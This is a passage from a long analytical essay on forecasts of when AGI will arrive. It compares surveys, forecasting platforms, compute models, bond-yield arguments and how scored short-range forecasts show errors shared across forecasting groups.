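| | October 2022 | 2039 | 17 | 2072 |
| | February 2025 | July 2032 | 7 | 2075 |
| | July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 | 2076 |

(The 2022 survey's wait is 37 years for those who give its median as 2059, as Portfolio does. The December 2024 wait is closer to 17 years if one counts from the month of the survey. One saved copy of the July 2026 Metaculus median shows November 2030, which would make the wait about four years.)

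A constant wait clearly fits neither series. Over eight years, the survey's wait fell by 27 years. Eight of those 27 years came from time passing, and the other 19 came from respondents moving the date earlier. The date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, as expected if respondents had a particular year in mind and had learned little to change it. Nearly all of the revision came in the next two rounds.

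The fall on Metaculus was even larger. Sarma and colleagues describe a drop from 50 years to five as of 2025, while the saved copy from February of that year shows about seven.

The survey answers about jobs are also evidence against the idea that people habitually answer "twenty years" to every question. Respondents put full automation of labour 122 years away in 2016, 142 in 2022 and 74 in December 2024.

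A habit that can produce a wait of 50 years in 2020 and six in 2026 doesn't predict anything, so it can't explain why forecasts agree. The habit view therefore isn't saved by arguing that the comfortable distance has shrunk because a forecast now has to be closer to sound interesting. The usual motive, that forecasters expect to retire before the date arrives, also fits the newest forecasts badly. In October 2026, Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted AGI for 2027. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction may be hard to score because it doesn't define AGI, but Benaich can't expect to retire before then.

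The change rules out a constant wait in these two series, but not other shared biases, such as overreacting to impressive products.

### Forecasts now in the old range

The habit explanation does fit the time when people most often said that forecasts agreed. Of the five judgment-based forecasts in Epoch AI's 2023 review, those from Metaculus, Cotra and Samotsvety predicted waits of 17, 18 and about 20 years from the date each was made, all within Armstrong and Sotala's window. The other two, from the AI Impacts survey and Karnofsky, predicted waits of nearly forty years.

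By 2026 the Metaculus forecast had dropped well below the range of 15 to 25 years, but the surveys had moved into it. The latest AI Impacts median was 18 years ahead when researchers answered. LEAP's panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to Lee. Its median was 2050 for experts, 24 years ahead, and 2047 for superforecasters, 21 years ahead. It is a little suspicious that two large surveys with different definitions both produced medians in the range that people were choosing decades ago.

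The match is weaker than it first appears. LEAP's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and without that assumption the experts' median is around 2057, or 31 years away. AI Impacts gets a single date by combining answers to two question formats, whose medians in 2023 were 17 and 34 years away. A forecast wait that falls from 45 years to under ten must also pass through the range of fifteen to twenty-five years, so one result in that range is not evidence that respondents are answering from habit. If they are, the wait should now stop falling.

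The next AI Impacts survey could start to show whether respondents are tracking AI or giving the same wait out of habit. If the median forecast stays 18 years away, it will be 2045 in a 2027 survey and 2048 in a 2030 survey. If respondents are tracking AI, the median should depend on what has happened since December 2024, and so far most of the news points to a date before 2042. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and superforecasters even less. A median of 2045 in 2027 would therefore be decent evidence of habit, especially if AI kept improving quickly until then.

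If progress slows, the test becomes much harder to interpret, because careful forecasters should also move their dates later as time passes. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, an increase of about two percentage points a year. If 2027 passes without HLMI and they learn nothing else, their new median should be the year to which they originally gave 55%, which is two or three years after 2047. If they instead forecast HLMI the same number of years away out of habit, their median would move four years. Researchers would probably need a decade of survey rounds to distinguish careful updating from habit, because the two differ by only a year or two between rounds.

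The forecast wait cannot keep falling at its recent rate. It dropped by six years between the last two rounds, and if it kept falling by six years annually, it would reach zero in 2027. The decline has to slow whether or not respondents habitually answer fifteen to twenty-five years, so a smaller drop in the next round would be little evidence of that habit. A wait that stayed near 18 years for several rounds, through both good and bad years for AI, would be much stronger evidence.

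LEAP may give a clearer answer because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. If the forecast wait stayed constant, the panel's conditional medians in spring 2029 would be 2053 for experts and 2050 for superforecasters. Researchers could also check whether each member's wait stays constant, which they can't do with a new sample of conference authors. A member who said 20 years in 2026 and 20 years again in 2029, after large changes in what AI can do, would need to explain why the wait hadn't changed.

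In the clearest recent case of a nearly constant wait, the wait is much shorter than twenty years. Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was about two and a half years away in July 2023, just under three in February 2025, two in October 2025, and still about two in the later of two saved copies from July 2026. The date moved 31 months later in 36 months, almost as fast as Platt's law would require. Habit could explain this, but so could the question's conditions. If forecasters think a single system could meet all the conditions at any time, but that someone still has to build and test it, they could reasonably keep saying "about two years" until someone does.

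## The direction of bias in each method

Forecasters who habitually predict that AI is a fixed number of years away can give dates that are too early in one decade and too late in the next. Most of the other suspected biases push a method's dates in one direction, and that direction affects how much evidence agreement between methods provides.

Suppose one method's dates are always too early and another's are always too late. If the early method gives 2035 and the late one gives 2050, AI must arrive between those years. If both give 2040, it must arrive in about 2040. But if both methods are always too early, dates of 2035 and 2050 show only that AI will arrive after 2050, and more methods with an early bias would never supply an upper limit.

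Nobody can measure the bias in a forecast date for AGI until AGI arrives. In some cases, people can measure errors in a forecast's inputs or gaps between groups of forecasters. In others, they have only an argument that a bias should exist.

### Biological anchors

The inputs to biological anchors have a measured bias toward late dates. Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox's figure was 10.7-fold. At the slower rate, the same increase in compute takes 1.85 times as long. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's takeoff model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

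Cotra and Davidson forecast spending fairly well. Their largest error was in their estimate of algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. That error accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The smaller errors, such as ignoring the growing length of training runs, also made their forecast dates later.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't work directly on a benchmark for it. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching the 2012 system was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

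These corrections show that the model's date is too late only if the rest of the model is right. Karnofsky points out that the model treats computation as the only major obstacle, which could make its dates too early. Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give an AI a huge number of tries at tasks such as scientific research. If that last problem took 15 years to solve after the computation became affordable, a corrected date of 2030 would be 15 years too early. This bias is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

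### Limits on the date

Karnofsky accepts that the biological anchors model could be wrong in either direction, but he still finds it useful for ruling out some forecasts, an approach he calls bounding. A climate model is meant to include every major influence on temperature, so its output is a best estimate. Because biological anchors leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, Karnofsky doesn't treat its median as the most likely date for TAI. He uses the model to judge when a shortage of computation would stop being a good reason to doubt that TAI will have arrived.

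Cotra projects that developers in 2060 could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where even one try takes an enormous amount of computation. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if TAI hadn't arrived by then. He would usually put the probability of something he describes this way at 60–65%, but he lowers it to 50% here because he thinks such a claim carries some burden of proof. By 2100, developers could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. By 2036, they might be able to afford enough computation for TAI, but only if it needs relatively little and several other uncertain things go well.

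| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges are wide, but they exclude some forecasts. Davidson's semi-informative priors give 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, both below the lower limits. By late 2026, several forecasts were above the upper limit for 2036. Metaculus forecasters and Astral Codex Ten both gave AGI a better than 50% chance of arriving by 2036, although AGI could arrive some years before its effects are large enough to count as TAI.

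Faster algorithmic progress supports Karnofsky's lower limits and undermines his upper limit for 2036, because developers will be able to afford the largest training runs sooner than Cotra projected. Cotra's own range extended much further past her best guess for TAI's arrival than before it. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her best guess was 2050, while her conservative inputs gave a median of 2090 and her aggressive ones 2040.

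The lower limits still depend on the claim that researchers with plenty of computation and several decades would probably find a way to build TAI. Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky suggested, that researchers without the right idea could waste almost any amount of computation has no reason to accept a 25% chance of TAI by 2060.

### Time horizons

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score most of the results. Real projects often have vague goals and results that take months to judge. AI agents probably do worse on them, so forecasts based on METR's tasks are likely to give dates that are too early.

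The size of this bias depends on whether the gap stays constant. If agents can handle real projects only a quarter as long as their measured horizon, they are two doublings behind, which adds eight months at a four-month doubling time. But if the length of those projects takes twice as long to double as the measured horizon does, the whole remaining wait doubles. The OpenAI figures that Naam cites suggest slower growth in real work, but they cover only June to October 2026.

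Test suites can also make forecast dates too late when their longest tasks become too easy. If a suite's longest task takes 20 hours, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and one with an 80-hour horizon would both pass nearly everything, so progress would appear to have stalled. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. They also report that test questions have leaked into training data, which raises scores without improving ability and so makes forecast dates too early.

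### Surveys

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that surveys of AI researchers give dates that are too early because optimists are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic are more likely to specialise in AGI.

In the collection of public predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used, the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher in other areas. People outside AI gave dates several decades later still. The samples were small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers since 2000, 16 from other AI researchers and 6 from people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

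The gap doesn't prove that AGI researchers are biased, because they may know something that the others don't. AI Impacts treats the gap as a rough maximum for the bias. The conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys mostly work on other kinds of AI, so their bias should be smaller than that of AGI researchers.

Slow updating biases survey dates in the other direction, making them too late. Todd found that AI experts had expected too little progress over 18 months, and the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Both suggest that researchers' expectations had lagged behind progress. Publication delays add to the problem, since the answers that AI Impacts published in September 2026 were 21 months old. Respondents' limited forecasting skill is also a reason to trust their dates less, but it doesn't by itself make those dates late, because an unskilled forecaster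 can be wrong in either direction.

### Platforms and prediction markets

The checkable conditions that forecasting platforms use may be met before AGI arrives, which would make their dates too early. But Metaculus's robotics requirement could delay its date until well after AI can do most office work.

Enthusiasm probably makes dates on forecasting platforms early too, which would explain why Metaculus's 2022 date was earlier than those of the XPT's experts and superforecasters. As with AGI researchers, the gap has been measured, but the explanation is a guess.

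In prediction markets, traders may leave a wrong price alone because correcting it ties up their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within ten years, the true chance is 30%, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. If every payout comes at the end of the ten years, a "yes" is worth about 20 cents today and a "no" about 47 cents. At any "yes" price between 20 and 53 cents, neither side is worth buying, so the market could show a probability of 50% and nobody would have a reason to correct it. (A platform that pays interest on traders' money would reduce this problem.)

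The direction of the error in prediction markets is unclear. A "yes" bet can pay out as soon as AGI arrives, while a "no" bet pays out only at the deadline, so traders have less reason to correct a price that is too high. This would make the market's dates too early. But a trader who expects AGI to kill everyone or make money worthless has little reason to buy "yes", which would make the dates too late. Thin trading can distort the price in either direction.

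### The argument from interest rates

Government bonds avoid the problem of thin trading because their market is enormous. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if investors expected TAI soon. They define TAI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

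The simplest version of the theory is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of extinction,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 percentage points to the rate. Chow and colleagues also found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada had preceded faster growth, although they acknowledge that the observations aren't independent of one another.

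Investors who are unsure about TAI should push rates up by much less. Suppose they think there is a probability q that a bond's payout will be worthless to them when it matures in h years, because they are either dead or already have everything they want. If nothing else changes, the bond's price falls by the fraction q, and its annual yield rises by about

−ln(1 − q) / h.

A 50% chance of such an outcome within ten years would add about 7 percentage points to the ten-year yield, but the same chance spread over 30 years would add only 2.3 points to the 30-year yield.

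On 23 November 2026, US inflation-protected bonds yielded 2.78% over ten years and 3.19% over thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. If the ten-year yield included even odds of TAI, the rate without TAI would be about −4%, which is hard to believe. The same calculation for the thirty-year yield gives 0.9%, which is ordinary. On this theory, bond prices are good evidence that investors don't give TAI even odds by 2036, but weak evidence about what they expect by 2056.

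Halperin also thinks interest rates mainly rule out very fast growth soon. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that March, he said markets didn't seem to expect such growth within five or ten years, or perhaps 20. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5%.

Some economists doubt that interest rates would rise at all. Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, finds in a model that the risk-free rate can fall to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. This could happen if the gains from AI go mostly to shareholders, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI might make future goods much better as well as more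 plentiful. An extra dollar could then be worth more in the future than now, so people would save more.

If either is right, investors could expect TAI soon while rates stayed low, and anyone who inferred late dates from those rates would be wrong. Investors who expect TAI also have little reason to bet on higher rates if they think their winnings will be worthless, unless rates rise early enough for them to spend the money first.

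Bond yields' response to AI news doesn't fit the original argument well. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US yields around 30 dates on which leading laboratories released models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier. In a simple version of the standard theory, these falls mean that investors responded to news of AI progress by expecting either slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction or limitless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's, but say they can't tell from their data which is right.

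The estimated effect also depends on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With those releases included, the cumulative effect of AI releases on yields was hard to distinguish from zero.

Real rates rose during 2026, but this doesn't show that investors had begun to expect TAI. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) attributes much of the rise to borrowing by governments and AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) emphasises the strong economy, including AI spending, yet forecasts growth of only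 2.1% in 2027. It also reports that the two-year yield had risen by 1.17 percentage points in 2026 and the 30-year yield by 0.49. If investors had come to expect TAI in the 2030s, long-term yields should have risen more than two-year yields, because a two-year bond matures before then.

### Outside-view priors and laboratory leaders

Outside-view priors probably give late dates because they leave out, by design, most of what people know about recent AI, although the versions that count computing power include some of the progress indirectly. Epoch AI read Davidson's priors as an 11% chance that AI arrives by 2050. If recent progress is five times as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, the 11% becomes 38%. A ratio of about eight would raise it to 50%. Someone who thinks recent systems are a dead end would use a much smaller ratio, and might find the priors about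 right.

The suspected bias in forecasts by AI company leaders is toward early dates. Sarma and colleagues report that some of these leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Such forecasts help a company raise money and recruit staff. The leaders also see unreleased models and internal results, so their dates may be earlier partly because they know more. Nobody has separated the effect of commercial interest from that of inside knowledge, and the commercial interest doesn't prove that the dates are wrong.

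### Which predictions people hear about

Even if forecasters had no bias on average, published predictions could be too early. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers may prefer more alarming books. If ten people write about life in 2050, those who expect human-level AI before then will mention it, while the others may leave it out.

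People who collect predictions can add to the bias. Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitch Kapor bet that none would. An early version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. Members of another group had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never, and the collection included only those who chose 70 years.

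AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing public statements with surveys, in which people answer whether or not they have something striking to say. The median prediction in public statements was less than a decade earlier than in surveys. That estimate is very rough, and it dates from 2015, when far fewer people were making predictions about AI. Some pressures also bias public statements toward later dates, since a researcher who expects AGI in three years may keep quiet to avoid sounding like a crank.

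Summaries of surveys can introduce a similar bias by quoting only the HLMI median. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* recommends quoting a 20% date and an 80% date instead.

### When opposite biases enclose the true date

Two methods with opposite biases enclose the true date only if any error they share is small enough. Suppose AI will arrive in year T. One method is e years too early, another is l years too late, and both also have a shared error of s years, which is negative if it makes dates earlier. Their dates are

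T − e + s and T + l + s.

Suppose one method's forecast is e years too early, another's is l years too late, and a shared error then moves both forecasts by s years, where a negative s means earlier. The true date lies between the forecasts only if s is between −l and e. For example, suppose AI arrives in 2050 and each method has a bias of five years. Without a shared error, the methods give 2045 and 2055. If a shared error makes both dates ten years earlier, they give 2035 and 2045. The range is still ten years wide, but it no longer includes 2050.

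Metaculus (2033) and the AI Impacts survey (2042) may not give reliable early and late bounds for AGI, because both dates could be too early. The Metaculus forecasters and the surveyed researchers may both be counting on continued growth in computing power. By the rough calculation used earlier, halving that growth from 2029 would move their dates to 2037 and 2055, so AGI could easily arrive after 2042. Selection could also bias both dates early, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely both to study AI and to forecast it on Metaculus.

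The survey's dates also aren't certain to be too late. Like most of the methods, surveys have suspected biases in both directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Using outside-view priors as the late method would be safer, but their median is after 2100, so the range would be too wide to be much use.

The best-measured biases mostly make dates too late, but this doesn't mean that the forecasts are too late overall. Anyone can check a forecast of algorithmic progress after five years. Many of the suspected biases toward early dates concern questions that are much harder to check, such as whether enough computation will produce TAI or whether success on tidy tasks will carry over to whole jobs.

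| Method | Suspected bias | Effect on dates | Measured or argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Underestimates algorithmic progress | Late | Measured in the input |
| Biological anchors | Treats computation as the only major obstacle | Early | Argued |
| Time horizons | Uses cleaner tasks than real work | Early | Argued, with a few months of data |
| Time horizons | Runs out of long tasks | Late | Saturation measured, effect on dates argued |
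| Surveys | Optimists enter the field | Early | Gap between groups measured, cause argued |
| Surveys | Respondents update slowly | Late | Measured on short-range progress |
| Platforms | Rules set a low bar | Early, though some conditions are demanding | Argued |
| Platforms | Enthusiasts take part | Early | Gap between groups measured, cause argued |
| Prediction markets | Money is tied up and few people trade | Unclear | Argued |
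| Interest rates | Rates may stay low even if investors expect TAI | Late | Argued, with mixed evidence from bond yields |
| Outside-view priors | Leave out most recent progress | Late | Argued from how the method works |
| Laboratory leaders | Commercial interest | Early | Argued |
| Public predictions in general | Early dates get more publicity | Early | Roughly measured at under a decade |

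## What scored forecasts show about shared error

Many of the groups that give dates for AGI have also forecast nearer events, and some of those forecasts can already be scored. If the groups keep erring in the same direction on those forecasts, their agreement about AGI is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent groups would be.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those were about AI's results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

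| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress on all four questions. If the errors had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. They probably weren't independent, because language models got better at nearly everything after 2022, and a forecaster who underestimated that one change would have been wrong on every question.

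The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So these forecasters weren't simply cautious about all new technology. But on all six questions the two groups missed in the same direction. (The Forecasting Research Institute chose these six to illustrate its findings, and the other 32 may look different.)

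The XPT's forecasts for the MATH benchmark were too low, even though some participants knew that other forecasters had recently made the same mistake about AI. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of AI benchmark scores on the platform Hypermind. The forecast for MATH in mid-2022 was 12.7%, and the best system reached 50.3%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) quotes an XPT participant who cited those numbers as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

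Discussion made the superforecasters agree more. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of their dates for "advanced AI" fell by 38% during the tournament, while the nine AI specialists' rose by 35%. Nobody can score those dates yet, but the superforecasters did worse than the specialists on the four AI questions that have resolved, so their growing agreement is no reason to trust them more.

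Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's results from 2021 to 2023 as evidence that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, but the very large misses they quote come from the first year. The second year's errors went in both directions. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median of 76.3% for mid-2023, above the actual result of 69.6%. Steinhardt's own forecast was slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. Hypermind's was reasonable on MATH and far too low on MMLU.

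### When everyone starts from the same number

The closest agreement in the scored record comes from the LEAP panel. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public.

The respondents may have agreed because they all started from the same figure, the record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute gives this baseline in its summary but doesn't say outright that respondents saw it. They probably did, since LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on an earlier round, presents its questions with background material and past values.

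The forecasts are also close to what a person would get by extending METR's older seven-month trend from that baseline. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight and a half months to the end of December requires doubling every 7.1 months. The superforecasters' median implies a doubling time of 6.9 months, and the public's implies 8.4. Three groups with very different knowledge of AI could therefore have reached nearly the same answer from two public numbers, the baseline and the older doubling time.

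The groups agreed much less when forecasting further from the baseline. Superforecasters' median date for the 80% horizon to reach eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, so the experts' forecast for the end of 2026 fits poorly with their 2030 date.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That already exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months to go. The final figure could still be close to 3.5 hours. If it is six hours, which Todd forecast and thought was on track in October, all three groups' forecasts will have been too low by at least two and a half hours, while differing from one another by only half an hour.

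In another survey, an outdated baseline probably contributed to a shared error. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores their answers. One question asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

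By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning about $6.4 billion between them. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the older figure forecasters were shown. The same growth from the newer figure would have given about $22 billion. By this estimate, the old baseline accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall, and underestimating growth accounts for the rest.

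News, like a displayed number, can lead many forecasters to make the same error. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 30% below the eventual result. Afterwards it was about 10% above it. Many respondents had seen the announcement and overreacted to it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

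LEAP's panel has also underestimated progress on harder tests. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years early. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance was smaller than it appears from the scores.

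In Todd's October 2026 review, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He estimates that when leaders promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

Much of Todd's evidence comes from LEAP, where he is a panelist, so he and the Forecasting Research Institute scored some of the same forecasts in their reviews. In August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

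Todd's explanation of his errors suggests a way that many people could have made the same error separately. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends. This was reasonable given the uncertainty, but when the faster trend continued, everyone who had done it had predicted too little progress.

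The largest miss Todd reports is in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, which may take years, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

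Even very good forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. About a month after making her forecasts for 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the ones about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI 2027 is the best-documented forecast that overestimated the pace of AI progress. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress occurred at about 65% of the predicted pace, so 12 months brought roughly eight months of the progress the scenario described.

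The figure depends on how one averages. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. AI Futures Project averaged by category instead because it considered computing power a weaker indicator of what AI could do. The score for how much AI speeds up research was poor mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. One author explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that they had changed their minds about the level more than about the rate of growth.

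By August 2026 the project's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to Todd. He counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, though it was too fast overall. The scenario's dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts, so a pace below 100% doesn't by itself mean those medians were too early. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

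Respondents to the AI Digest survey also expected AGI early, and half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. Yet some of their forecasts for 2025 were too high and others were too low.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Direction of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost exact |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
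| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Almost exact |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

AI 2027 also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Faults in the benchmark may explain some of the gap. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

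Some individuals predicted much faster progress than occurred. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Another commentator gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem that year, which the paper grades as false. Bold public claims get recorded more often than cautious ones, so these examples don't show how common such errors were.

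### How strongly the errors go together

The XPT results allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the two groups' errors. The estimate assumes that each forecast was a bell curve and that each probability was the chance of a result at least that good. A result with a 9.3% chance then lies 1.3 standard deviations above the middle of the forecast. In the order of the first table, the superforecasters missed by 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations, and the domain experts by 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 1.4. These misses have a correlation of about 0.97. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the two groups count as 1.02 independent sources.

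That figure is almost certainly too high. It rests on four questions about one burst of progress, and the groups had spent months discussing them together. Each group's forecast was also an average of many people's forecasts, and averaging removes individual mistakes and leaves mostly the shared ones.

A more cautious estimate uses only the direction of the misses. If two groups' errors have a correlation of r and neither group leans consistently one way, the chance that they miss on the same side is

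1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. Independent groups would miss on the same side half the time, and on all six AI and green-technology questions only 1.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, they would do so on about 70% of questions, and on all six about 12% of the time. The six shared misses are therefore hard to explain if the groups were independent, but they don't require a correlation anywhere near 0.97.

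If the true figure is between 0.6 and 0.97, the two groups provide as much evidence as 1.02 to 1.25 independent groups, and five such groups would provide as much as 1.0 to 1.5. This is a guess from very little data. The XPT's AI questions weren't independent of one another, and the choice of examples probably favours shared surprises.

Other results show that the errors are not all the same. Across the 38 XPT questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which couldn't happen if everyone had made identical mistakes. Most of those questions weren't about AI, so FrontierMath is a better example. The AI Digest respondents predicted its score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, while most of LEAP's panel expected a lower score even at the end of 2026.

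Forecasters with opposite leanings can still share errors. AI 2027 generally expected faster progress than LEAP's panel did, and on many measures the outcome has fallen between their forecasts. But revenue grew faster than either expected. AI 2027 had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, both AI 2027 and the AI Digest respondents overestimated progress. In these cases, whether forecasts were too high or too low depended more on the subject than on the forecaster, as one would expect if they had relied on the same information.

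### What short-range scores can say about AGI

Most of the scored questions concern benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. A group that underestimates benchmark scores therefore doesn't necessarily expect AGI too late. One reader of the AI 2027 grading pointed to a METR finding that software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. The main exception is revenue, which measures what customers will pay for and grew faster than almost everyone predicted.

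Forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over whether high scores mean AGI is closer, and a perfect record of forecasting FrontierMath scores wouldn't settle that question.

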